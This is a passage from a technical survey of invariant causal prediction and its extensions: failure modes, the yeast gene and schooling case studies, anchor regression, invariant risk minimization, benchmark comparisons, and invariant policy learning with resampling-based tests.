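| $\{X_1\}$ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 95 |
| $\{X_2\}$ | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3,400 |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | 0.52 | 0.68 | 620 |

The true set is the easiest to reject, and $\{X_2\}$ is the hardest because $X_2$ responds to $Y$ and so reflects most of the disturbance. With 500 observations per environment, the test rejects $\emptyset$ and $\{X_1\}$ but accepts $\{X_2\}$ in about 85% of samples, and ICP then reports $X_2$, an effect of the target, as its cause. A goodness-of-fit cutoff doesn't prevent this, since $\{X_2\}$ appears to fit well. With 10,000 observations, the test rejects every set, and ICP no longer makes this error.

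Peters and colleagues propose a variant for analysts who suspect a few interventions on the target but don't know which environments contain them. The analyst assumes that at most $V$ environments do, and accepts a set of predictors if it passes the invariance test in at least one group containing all but $V$ of the environments. With ten environments and $V = 2$, there are 45 groups of eight to test. At least one group is free of interventions on the target, and in that group the test accepts the true set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the guarantee holds without a correction for the number of groups.

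This tolerance also makes false sets easier to accept. In the earlier example with environments A, B and C, only B changes the cause. If $V = 1$, the analyst must consider leaving out B, and the empty set passes in A and C. An informative change must therefore appear in more than $V$ environments.

### Wrong functional form and feedback

A linear test usually rejects every set of predictors when the true relation is curved. If $Y = X^2$ plus noise and $X$ has variance 1, the regression slope is 0 in an environment where $X$ has mean 0, and 2 in one where $X$ has mean 1. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an exception, a nonlinear example in which only a set containing an effect of the target passes.

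Feedback breaks the assumption when it passes through the target, but is harmless if it runs only among other variables and leaves the target's noise independent of its causes. Suppose $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = \tfrac12 Y + \varepsilon_X$ at equilibrium, where the noise terms are independent and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 1. Raising the variance of $\varepsilon_X$ from 1 to 4 changes the slope of the regression of $Y$ on $X$ from 1.20 to 1.06, and the variance of $Y$ from 8 to 20. Both $\{X\}$ and the empty set therefore fail the invariance test, and the method returns no causes. The hidden-variable version still works here, since $Y - X = \varepsilon_Y$ in both environments. Peters and colleagues leave more general feedback as an open question.

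### Weak power and how to tell the problems apart

A weak test doesn't violate the method's assumptions. The extra sets it accepts can only shrink the output, so the guarantee holds unless the test rejects the true set, as in the example with a disturbed target. Power therefore matters for avoiding false causes only when an assumption is already wrong, but an analyst can rarely rule that out.

Several violations make every set fail, so it takes further checks to distinguish them.

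| Problem | Typical output | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Empty, sometimes indirect causes | The hidden-variable version accepts some sets |
| Intervention on the target | Empty with enough data, otherwise possibly an effect | Some sets pass after leaving out one or two environments |
| Wrong functional form | Usually empty, occasionally an effect | Residuals curve against the predictors within a single environment |
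| Feedback through the target | Usually empty | Same as for a hidden confounder; telling them apart takes knowledge of the system |
| Weak power | Empty or incomplete | The test accepts many sets, often including the empty one |

None of these checks is conclusive. Leaving out environments, for instance, also reduces power, so sets may pass for that reason alone.

### Simulations with known causes

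The original simulations by Peters and colleagues used models with 5 to 40 variables and no hidden ones. Each dataset had 100 to 500 observations from an undisturbed environment and 100 to 500 from a disturbed one. The disturbed variables were chosen at random and could include the target, so the simulations also covered violations of the assumption that the target is undisturbed.

ICP still kept its rate of false causes within the chosen limit, although LiNGAM was more often the best at recovering the exact set of causes. GIES, which searches for the whole graph and is given the list of disturbed variables, was best in 14 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM needs non-Gaussian noise. Pooling two Gaussian environments with different variances met this need by producing a non-Gaussian mixture, but no theory justifies using LiNGAM this way.

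Peters and colleagues found no single feature of the settings that explained which method did best. Some targets had no causes, and for those an empty output counted as exact recovery.

ICP's performance depends heavily on the number of environments. In the ten-candidate simulations by Wu and colleagues, it did very well with 20 environments but returned nothing in most runs with only a few. The original simulations used only two environments.

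### Yeast genes

The best-known test on real data uses activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes, taken from 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion samples as another, then looked for the causes of each gene's activity.

The researchers split the deletions into three blocks and searched for causes using two blocks at a time, which left the third as deletions the method had not seen. They excluded any deletion of the target gene, since that would have been an intervention on the target. For each target, a boosting algorithm (which builds a prediction from many small steps) selected ten candidate genes, and ICP tested sets of up to three. They kept only results in which ICP identified a single cause.

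A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of random guesses would pass. Of the eight ICP predictions that could be checked against the data, six were correct. If the pairs were independent, guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. No rival method got more than two of its eight strongest predictions right.

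The result depends on the goodness-of-fit cutoff. Besides 0.1, Peters and colleagues also tried 0.01:

| Test and selection of candidates | Correct at cutoff 0.1 | Correct at cutoff 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Method II, boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Method II, lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Method I, boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Method I, lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

With Method II and boosting, the looser cutoff added 13 predictions, of which only three were correct. We would expect this if a poor fit signals a violated assumption. Method I shows no such pattern, but its numbers are too small to conclude much from.

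Every version of ICP beat guessing, so the method did find real effects. Peters and colleagues set the significance level so that ICP's formal guarantee would keep the chance of even one false cause in the whole study at 1%, but two of the eight predictions failed the check. They mention nonlinear relations, hidden variables and flaws in the experiments as possible reasons. The check can also be wrong, since it relies on a single sample per deletion. It also counts indirect effects as correct, so it can't show whether ICP found direct causes.

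Wu and colleagues repeated the study with 262 ordinary samples, again giving ICP a shortlist of ten candidates per target. Of the methods they plotted, ICP had the second-highest precision and the lowest recall, so its predictions were often right but it missed most effects. Their Bayesian method also made 27 of ICP's 67 correct predictions. The two methods therefore found largely different effects.

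They also compared their results with the ten most stable findings of a 2016 analysis by Meinshausen and others, who ran ICP on 50 resampled datasets and kept the findings that recurred. Nine of the ten had passed the deletion check. The new run of ICP recovered six of those nine and returned nothing for the targets of the other three. For the tenth target, it returned four genes that cannot be checked with the available deletions. Resampling probably helps, although nine out of ten overstates its accuracy because it covers only the strongest findings. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) applied another Bayesian method to the same ten targets and also recovered the core validated effects but returned empty sets for some targets.

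### Schooling

Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to the data on US school pupils and their bachelor's degrees. The data covered 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 high schools, with 13 candidate causes, including test scores, family income and parents' education. All the data came from one setting, so the researchers split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, the median distance. They assumed that distance had no direct effect on completing a degree.

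At $\alpha = 0.1$, ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets. All of them contained the two variables that ICP reports as causes, the test score (a positive effect) and a father without a degree (a negative effect). ICP accepted about three quarters of the 2,048 sets that contain both. The difference in degree rates between pupils near a college and pupils far from one disappeared only after accounting for both variables.

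Nobody knows the true causes here, and no experiment can assign pupils a different father or test score. For this reason, Peters and colleagues did not compare ICP with other methods on these data, though they call the effect of test scores plausible.

The split by distance is questionable. Parents who value education may choose to live near a college and also encourage their children to get a degree. Their attitudes would then affect both the environment and the target, and ICP could report variables that merely reflect those attitudes. The theorem about ancestors does not cover this case, because it assumes that nothing affects the environment. Distance may also affect the target directly, for example through the cost of living away from home. In a large enough sample, a direct effect should make every set fail. The many accepted sets are some evidence against a strong direct effect, but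 the test could miss a weak one.

Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) applied ICP to a language model's answers in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, and they too checked the results mainly by whether they were plausible. They repeatedly asked the model which of two invented patients a third resembled more, and inferred correlations between clinical measurements from its choices. The environments were different patient populations described in the prompt. ICP returned a small set of plausible links, but these describe the model's answers and may not hold for patients. The test also compared only regression slopes, while the prompts specified different means. In a linear model, a shift in means leaves every slope unchanged, so the test can't detect the differences the prompts were meant to create.

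### Newer tests on physical and genetic data

A better test needs a real system whose causes are known, and these are rare. Researchers often use a dataset on 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, but *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that several researchers have challenged the dataset's accepted causal graph.

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) introduced physical devices built for this purpose. One is a light tunnel, in which the settings of a light source and polarizers affect several sensors. Experimenters can intervene on parts of the tunnel. Its causal graph is known, so they can check whether a reported cause is direct, which they can't do with the yeast data. The version of the graph used in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery* has 20 variables and 39 arrows.

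Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ran ICP on data from three of the tunnel's environments. Their main comparison tested how well the selected variables predict in a fourth environment, not whether they are the true causes.

Kostin and colleagues also tried ICP on gene activity in single human cells. They took ten highly active genes, picked one at random as the target, and used one undisturbed environment and three in which experimenters had disturbed genes. ICP rejected all 512 possible sets of the other nine genes. Kostin and colleagues blame hidden variables, which is reasonable for ten genes from a much larger network. But nonlinear relations or a disturbance that reached the target gene would produce the same result. The yeast study faced similar problems and still produced correct predictions,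 partly because it searched for the causes of thousands of genes and reported results only for the few for which some set fitted well.

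## Predicting in a new environment with an invariant set

ICP reports the variables that all accepted sets share. This is suitable for finding causes but not for predicting in a new environment, because the shared variables may not form an invariant set. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) search for invariant sets in much the same way, but keep the accepted set with the lowest error on held-out data. If the test rejects every set, they use the one with the largest p-value.

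The two goals lead to different answers in the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. With environments A and C, which differ in the noise variance $w$ of $X_2$, ICP returns the empty set. Predicting $Y$ without predictors gives an error of 2, whereas the best accepted set, $\{X_1\}$, gives 1. With A and B, which differ only in the variance of $X_1$, ICP returns $\{X_1\}$, but the best accepted set is $\{X_1, X_2\}$, with an error of 0.5.

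Choosing $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is risky because neither A nor B disturbed $X_2$, and a new environment might. For cautious users, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting a prediction from every accepted set. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, one of these predictions comes from the true set.

### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

Suppose $S$ is an invariant set, and let $f_S(x)$ be the mean of $Y$ given $X_S = x_S$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that

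$$f_S \in \arg\min_f \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_S} \; E_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_S$ contains essentially all distributions in which $Y$ depends on $X_S$ as it did in training. In other words, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error over these distributions.

To see why, take any distribution $P$ in $\mathcal{P}_S$ and construct another, $Q$, that has the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ but draws the remaining features independently of both. $Q$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}_S$. Under $Q$, the remaining features carry no information about $Y$, so no predictor has lower error than $f_S$. The error of $f_S$ is the same under $Q$ as under $P$, so every other predictor's worst-case error over $\mathcal{P}_S$ is at least as large as that of $f_S$.

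The argument holds only if environments like $Q$ can occur. For chest X-rays, $Q$ might be a clinic where drains are unrelated to pneumothorax. If no such environment can occur, the error of $f_S$ is unchanged, but another predictor may have a lower worst-case error.

The theorem also assumes that $S$ stays invariant in the new environment, which nobody can test on the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without such an assumption. The theorem does not help to choose between invariant sets either. With A and B, it applies to both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, each over its own class of distributions. The parents are the safe choice for someone who trusts only the target's equation to stay the same.

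*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) allows for hidden confounders. In its model $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and may depend on hidden variables that also affect $X$. Interventions on $X$ do not change $\xi$, so the mean squared error of the causal function $f$ is the variance of $\xi$ under all of them. If one possible intervention, even a weak one, makes $X$ independent of the hidden variables, no predictor has a lower error than $f$ under that intervention, so $f$ has the lowest worst-case error.

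Finding $f$ is difficult because an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ estimates something else when there are hidden confounders. Christiansen and colleagues use instrumental variables to estimate $f$. They also show that if interventions move the predictors outside the range seen in training, any guarantee requires strong assumptions about the shape of $f$. Their method assumes that $f$ continues as a straight line beyond that range.

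### The price of invariance

A predictor that is safe against every shift can be poor when little changes. In environment A, where $w = 1$, the best predictor is $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. Its error is

$$Y - \tfrac12(X_1 + X_2) = \tfrac12(\varepsilon_Y - \varepsilon_2), \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{1+w}{4}.$$

The causal predictor $X_1$ always has an error variance of 1. If nothing changes, this is twice the error variance of the predictor that uses both variables. The two error variances are equal at $w = 3$, and in environment C, where $w = 4$, the predictor that uses both variables has an error variance of 1.25.

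We can also guard against a larger $w$ while keeping $X_2$ in the predictor. If $w$ can be anything up to $W$, giving $X_2$ a weight of $1/(1+W)$ and $X_1$ the rest minimizes the worst-case error. For $W = 9$, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the error never exceeds 0.9. The worst-case error is $W/(1+W)$, which is below 1 for any finite $W$. The causal predictor is the best choice only if $w$ has no limit, or if some intervention could completely remove the link between $Y$ and $X_2$.

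The causal predictor can also predict better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider effects of the form $X_2 = gY + \text{noise}$, where each environment draws its own coefficient $g$ at random. If $g$ averages zero, regression on the causes does better on average than regression on all predictors. If $g$ has a nonzero average, this is guaranteed only when $g$ varies enough between environments. In simulations with six predictors, three of them causes, their search beat pooled regression for any number of training environments. With more than five environments, it did as well as regression on only the true causes.

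### Anchor regression

Most real shifts are limited in size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size, and so falls between ordinary regression and a causal model. It uses anchors, variables from outside the system that make the data vary, such as environment labels. With all variables centred, write $r = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual and $P_A r$ for the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors predicts. With environment labels as anchors, $P_A r$ is the mean residual in each environment. The coefficients are

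$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors whose errors differ in mean between environments, and as $\gamma$ grows the solution approaches two-stage least squares. If the anchors are valid instruments, that limit gives the causal coefficients.

Suppose two hospitals supply equal amounts of data, all noise variances are 1, and local practice shifts $X_2$ up by 1 in one hospital and down by 1 in the other. Anchor regression then gives $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ and $X_1$ the rest. The table lists the mean squared error in a new hospital that shifts $X_2$ by 0, 2 or 4.

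| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X_2$ | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| $\infty$ (causal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, $\gamma$ gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in the training data, so $\gamma = 4$ suits a new hospital that might differ twice as much as the old ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. The protection against shifts holds even if the anchors directly affect the target or the hidden variables, although the causal coefficients then cannot be recovered.

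The method also takes little computation, since the analyst only multiplies the part of each variable that the anchors predict by $\sqrt\gamma$ and then runs ordinary least squares. But it accounts only for shifts in means. In environments A, B and C every variable has mean zero, so the penalty is always zero, and anchor regression gives the same answer as pooled least squares for every $\gamma$.

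### A few labels from the new environment

An analyst who can label some cases in the new environment does not have to guess how large the shift is. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. The causes of the disease form one invariant set. Adding a symptom may give a second, more predictive set if the symptom looks the same in both populations. The analyst trains a predictor for each set on the plentiful old data, then uses the new labels to choose between the predictors.

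The number of labels needed depends on the margin $\Delta$, the gap in error between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that about $\log(\text{number of candidates})/\Delta$ labels are enough, up to a constant, if the old data are plentiful and the predictors do not shift too much. They also prove that no method can reliably succeed with fewer. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ labels.

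In the three-variable example, the margin between $X_1$ and $(X_1+X_2)/2$ is $|3 - w|/4$, which is 0.5 at $w = 1$ and 0.05 at $w = 2.8$. Choosing between them takes ten times as many labels at the smaller margin, but the choice matters much less. Large shifts produce wide margins, so invariant candidates are most useful when the new environment differs a lot from the old ones.

### Invariant risk minimization

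All these methods need named variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which the 2019 paper of that name introduced, is meant for inputs such as pixels, where no subset is likely to be invariant. A neural network $\phi$ turns the input into features, and a predictor $f$ maps the features to the target. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\phi,\, f} \; \sum_e R^e(f \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that } f \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot \circ \phi) \text{ in every environment } e.$$

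This replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. The constraint is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version lets $\phi$ output the prediction itself and penalises any environment in which rescaling that prediction would reduce the error:

$$\min_\phi \; \sum_e \left[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dc} R^e(c\,\phi)\Big|_{c=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this, however many inputs there are.

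IRM can fail because a representation can combine variables in ways that a subset cannot. Suppose $X_1$'s variance is 4 in environment B and 1 in environment C, and $w$ is 1 in B and 4 in C. ICP identifies $\{X_1\}$ from these two environments. The combination $0.86X_1 + 0.17X_2$ also satisfies IRM's constraint, because regressing $Y$ on it gives a slope of 1 in both environments, apart from rounding. Its error is 0.73 in B and 0.81 in C, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so it scores better under IRM's objective. At $w = 20$, however, its error rises to about 1.25. A test on subsets avoids this mistake because the regression weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ between B and C. Adding environment A also rules out the combination.

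In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that, in their linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than features whose relation to the target varies. For nonlinear models, they showed that a representation can almost satisfy the penalty and still behave like one learned by ordinary training in environments unlike the training ones. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro found that IRM can fail with just two yes-or-no features and unlimited data. In some of their examples, IRM's practical version did worse in new environments than ordinary training.

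Benchmark results were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data performed as well as the best methods available. Researchers have since proposed many variants of IRM, and some use it as a baseline in reinforcement learning, but the evidence that it works is not much stronger. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) still describes the results of IRM and related methods as inconsistent, especially under severe shifts, where they should help most.

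### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural environments, such as different schools or types of insurance. For each task, they made a strict list of causal features, whose effect on the target is almost certain, and a longer list that also included arguably causal ones. The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are on the strict list (education, former smoking, sex and marital status), and 17, including those four, are at least arguably causal. Another six, including high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

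They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, choosing among them by accuracy in the training environments. The results were one-sided:

- Models with all features had the best accuracy in both old and new environments on all 16 tasks, within error bars.
- On seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.
- Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all features than with causal ones on seven tasks. Causal features did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common answer.
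- On the five tasks with likely effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments every time. On their own, the effects did extremely badly in two of the five.
- On the eight tasks with enough environments to run them, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.
- ICP named any causes on only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

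Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none significantly beat the full set. The few that did all came from the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same lists of features on fewer of these tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new environments.

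| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For boosted trees, nearly all the improvement came from relaxing the strict list of causes, and adding the remaining features made little difference. The neural network did slightly worse with all features included. Using all features may therefore look better largely because the strict list of causes was incomplete, and the theory does not predict that an incomplete list will be invariant. IRM's low scores are less informative, because Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each method. But Nastl and Hardt tuned every method over 50 trials and still found no benefit from IRM.

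### Why the causal features lost

As Nastl and Hardt say, these results do not contradict the theorems. The theorems assume that the chosen features form an invariant set, and they compare worst cases over a wide range of shifts. A benchmark measures accuracy in one or a few new environments, which may be far from the worst case. This difference can matter in practice. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a method that was only competitive on average across environments but beat all its rivals in the worst one.

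The benchmark results could have arisen because the other features hardly shifted or because the causal features were not invariant. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three tasks where causal features had done particularly badly and finds signs of both. Many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the target in every environment, while the relation changed most for some supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task. The paper concludes that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or missed hidden confounders.

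Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x is the causal feature and $r$ contains the others. They trained with $s = 1$. The model with all features did better when $s$ stayed at 1, and the causal model did better when $s$ changed to −1. If $r$ is independent of $x$, the two models are equally good at $s = \tfrac12$, so leaving $r$ out improves predictions only when the relation with $r$ loses more than half its strength. Nastl and Hardt's simulations likewise showed that causal features predict better only under a strong shift.

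The criticism of the feature lists is fair, but it is not an adequate defense of the method. Experts with access to the medical and social research could not list features that stayed invariant, and ICP, which tests for invariance, found none on five of six tasks. An analyst with similar data would probably do no better.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. State economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. In their simulation, $Y$ rises with $X$ within every environment, but the hidden variable makes the pooled slope negative, and IRM gets the sign wrong too. Giving the model each environment's summary statistics, such as the mean and quantiles of $X$, restores the right sign. Adding a feature that tracks the hidden variable reduces the error further, even if that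 feature does not cause $Y$.

This is a plausible account of why extra features help, but the evidence that it explains the benchmarks is weak. Reddy and colleagues try to show that the relation between features and target changes across environments by estimating how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known. The estimate is about 2 for seven of eight datasets. These figures cannot be right, because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information. The paper also asks a language model to list possible hidden confounders, but this does not confirm any of them.

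One of Nastl and Hardt's explanations for why ordinary training often outperforms prediction from an invariant set needs no hidden variables. If environments differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best predictor in one is the best in all of them. The full set of features is then invariant, and the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would select it too. Kostin and colleagues give two further reasons. The available environments may not be enough to identify which set is invariant, and an invariant set may predict poorly in the new environment.

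So for tabular data like these, a model with all the features is the sensible default. The case for an invariant set is stronger when someone can identify a large change that will affect particular features. Nastl and Hardt mention hospital records in which a new information system changed how staff recorded measurements in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, while models that used broader clinical concepts largely kept their accuracy.

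Another example is a model for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. In the training data, patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would rate them as low-risk. Sending them home on that basis would remove the treatment that had lowered their death rate, so the decision itself would cause the distribution shift.

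## Learning a policy that depends only on invariant features

Differences between hospitals can worsen a model's treatment choices, but only if its data lack relevant information. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) prove that if no relevant variable is hidden and every environment covers the same range of patients, an ordinary policy learned from pooled data is the best one for every environment, so testing for invariance does not improve it.

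### Bandits with several environments

Saengkyongam and colleagues study a contextual bandit with observed features $X$ and hidden variables $U$. A policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$ from $X$ alone, and the reward $R$ may depend on everything. In environment $e$, the data follow

$$U = s_e(X, U, \varepsilon_U), \quad X = h_e(X, U, \varepsilon_X), \quad A = g_\pi(X, \varepsilon_A), \quad R = f(X, U, A, \varepsilon_R).$$

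$X$ and $U$ each stand for several variables, which may affect one another as long as the graph has no cycles. How the features and hidden variables arise can differ between environments, but the equation for the reward is the same in all of them, as ICP requires for its target. The relation between the reward and the observed features can still change because $U$ is not recorded.

The learner has records from a few environments and wants a policy for a larger collection $\mathcal{E}$, which includes environments it has never seen. It tries to maximise the worst expected reward,

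$$V(\pi) = \inf_{e \in \mathcal{E}} E^{\pi,e}[R].$$

### When pooling is enough

Suppose the observed features account for all of the environment's influence on the reward, so that $X$ d-separates $R$ from $e$. Then the expected reward $Q(x,a)$ of action $a$ for a patient with features $x$ is the same in every environment. A policy that picks the action with the highest $Q(x,a)$ for each patient is therefore the best policy in every environment, including the worst one. With unlimited data, records from a single environment would be enough to learn this policy, so pooling environments helps only by adding more records.

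Hidden variables that only add noise to the reward are as harmless here as in ICP.

The result requires every combination of feature values to be possible in every environment; otherwise, the policy would have to extrapolate. It also assumes that the policy can be any function of the features. If a hospital must use a simple rule, such as one age cutoff for all patients, the best cutoff may depend on its mix of patients even though $Q$ is the same everywhere.

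### An example with a hidden trait

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, and an unrecorded trait $U$ affects which one works better. The records contain a blood marker $X_1 = gU + \varepsilon_1$ and another feature, $X_2$. The number $g$ depends on the hospital. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} X_2 + U + \varepsilon_R & \text{for action 0,} \\ -(X_2 + U) + \varepsilon_R & \text{for action 1,} \end{cases}$$

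where $U$, $X_2$ and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. This simplifies an example from Saengkyongam and colleagues.

In a hospital with $g = 1$, the best estimate of $U$ from the marker is $X_1/2$. The best policy therefore takes action 0 when $X_2 + X_1/2$ is positive and action 1 otherwise. If another hospital adopts this policy, its expected reward is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1 + g/2}{\sqrt{1 + (g^2+1)/4}}.$$

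The table compares it with a policy that uses only the sign of $X_2$ and with the best policy when $g$ is known.

| Hospital | Policy using $X_1$ and $X_2$, trained at $g=1$ | Policy using only $X_2$ | Best policy if $g$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $g = 0$ | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $g = -1$ | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $g = -3$ | −0.21 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

Giving every patient the same treatment earns 0 on average, so at $g = -3$ the policy trained on both features does worse than one that ignores the patients' records. The policy trained on both features beats the one that uses only $X_2$ whenever $g$ is above 1/4.

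Pooling data from more hospitals helps only partly. With equal amounts of data from a hospital with $g = 1$ and one with $g = 0$, a linear regression gives the marker a weight of 1/3, and the resulting policy earns 0.48 at $g = -1$. The pooled regression doesn't use the environment labels. Fitting each hospital separately gives the marker a weight of 1/2 at $g = 1$ and 0 at $g = 0$, a sign that the weight may change again in a new hospital.

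### Sets of features that are safe to act on

To find features like $X_2$, Saengkyongam and colleagues adapt the idea of an invariant set to policies. In the causal graph, every feature that the policy uses has an arrow into the action. For a set of features $S$, they remove the arrows into $A$ from all features outside $S$. The set is **d-invariant** if it d-separates the reward from the environment in the graph that remains:

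$$R \perp e \mid X_S \quad \text{when the action depends only on } X_S.$$

In the example, the set $\{X_2\}$ is d-invariant. The path $e \to X_1 \leftarrow U \to R$ is closed because $X_1$ is a collider, and the path $e \to X_1 \to A \to R$ disappears once the policy stops using $X_1$. Conditioning on any set that contains $X_1$ opens the first path. The empty set is also d-invariant, because the hospitals do not differ in $X_2$, but a policy that uses no features can earn only 0.

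A d-invariant set can include features that do not cause the reward. Suppose the hidden trait also affects a third feature, such as grip strength, and that feature arises in the same way at every hospital. Then $\{X_2, X_3\}$ is d-invariant too, and the policy can use grip strength as a sign of the trait. The policy should avoid features that the environment changes directly and that share a hidden cause with the reward, along with all descendants of those features.

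### Testing with records from another policy

Invariance is defined for a policy that uses only $S$, but the data come from the behaviour policy, which may have used other features. This can make a valid set look non-invariant.

Suppose doctors in the example chose action 0 with probability 0.8 when the marker was positive, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. At $g = 1$, patients with a high marker tend to have a high $U$, so the doctors usually picked the better treatment, while at $g = -1$ they usually picked the worse one. For patients with the same $X_2$, the mean reward is 0.34 in the first hospital and −0.34 in the second. A direct test with enough data would therefore reject $\{X_2\}$.

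Comparing only patients who received the same treatment doesn't solve the problem. Among those who received action 0, the mean reward is $X_2 + 0.34$ in one hospital and $X_2 - 0.34$ in the other, because the choice of treatment gives information about the marker, and therefore about $U$.

The solution is to resample the records so that they look as if a different policy had produced them. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, developed the general method. The analyst picks a test policy $\pi^S$ that uses only the features in $S$ and gives each record the weight

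$$r = \frac{\pi^S(a \mid x_S)}{\pi^0(a \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^0$ is the behaviour policy. For a test policy that tosses a fair coin, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a treatment the doctors favoured and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for one they didn't. In each environment, the analyst then draws a smaller sample of distinct records, with probabilities based on these weights, and runs the invariance test on it. In the new sample, the treatment no longer depends on the marker, and $\{X_2\}$ passes.

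Resampling is necessary because many invariance tests cannot use weights directly. Weighting works for averages over single records, but a rank-based test, for example, depends on the whole sample. Thams and colleagues avoid duplicate records because some tests are sensitive to them.

The method loses a lot of data. It keeps the test's level in large samples if the squared weights have a finite average and the new sample grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of original records. For 10,000 records, that suggests a new sample of about 100. Thams and colleagues prove that no resampling scheme can guarantee the level for every problem if the new sample grows faster than this.

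In practice, the limit on the resample size is often too strict. One suggested alternative is to increase the size step by step and use the largest one at which the resampled actions still fit the test policy. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, the false rejection rate stayed near 5% for resamples moderately larger than 100, but eventually rose as the size increased further.

If the weights never exceed $M$, rejection sampling is a better option. It keeps each record with probability $r/M$, which gives an exact sample from the test policy, so the statistical test holds its level even in small samples. In the example $M = 2.5$, so the analyst keeps every record with an unfavoured treatment and a quarter of the rest, or about 4,000 out of 10,000. If the doctors had chosen the unfavoured treatment only 1% of the time, about 200 records would remain, and if they had never chosen it, neither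 method would work.

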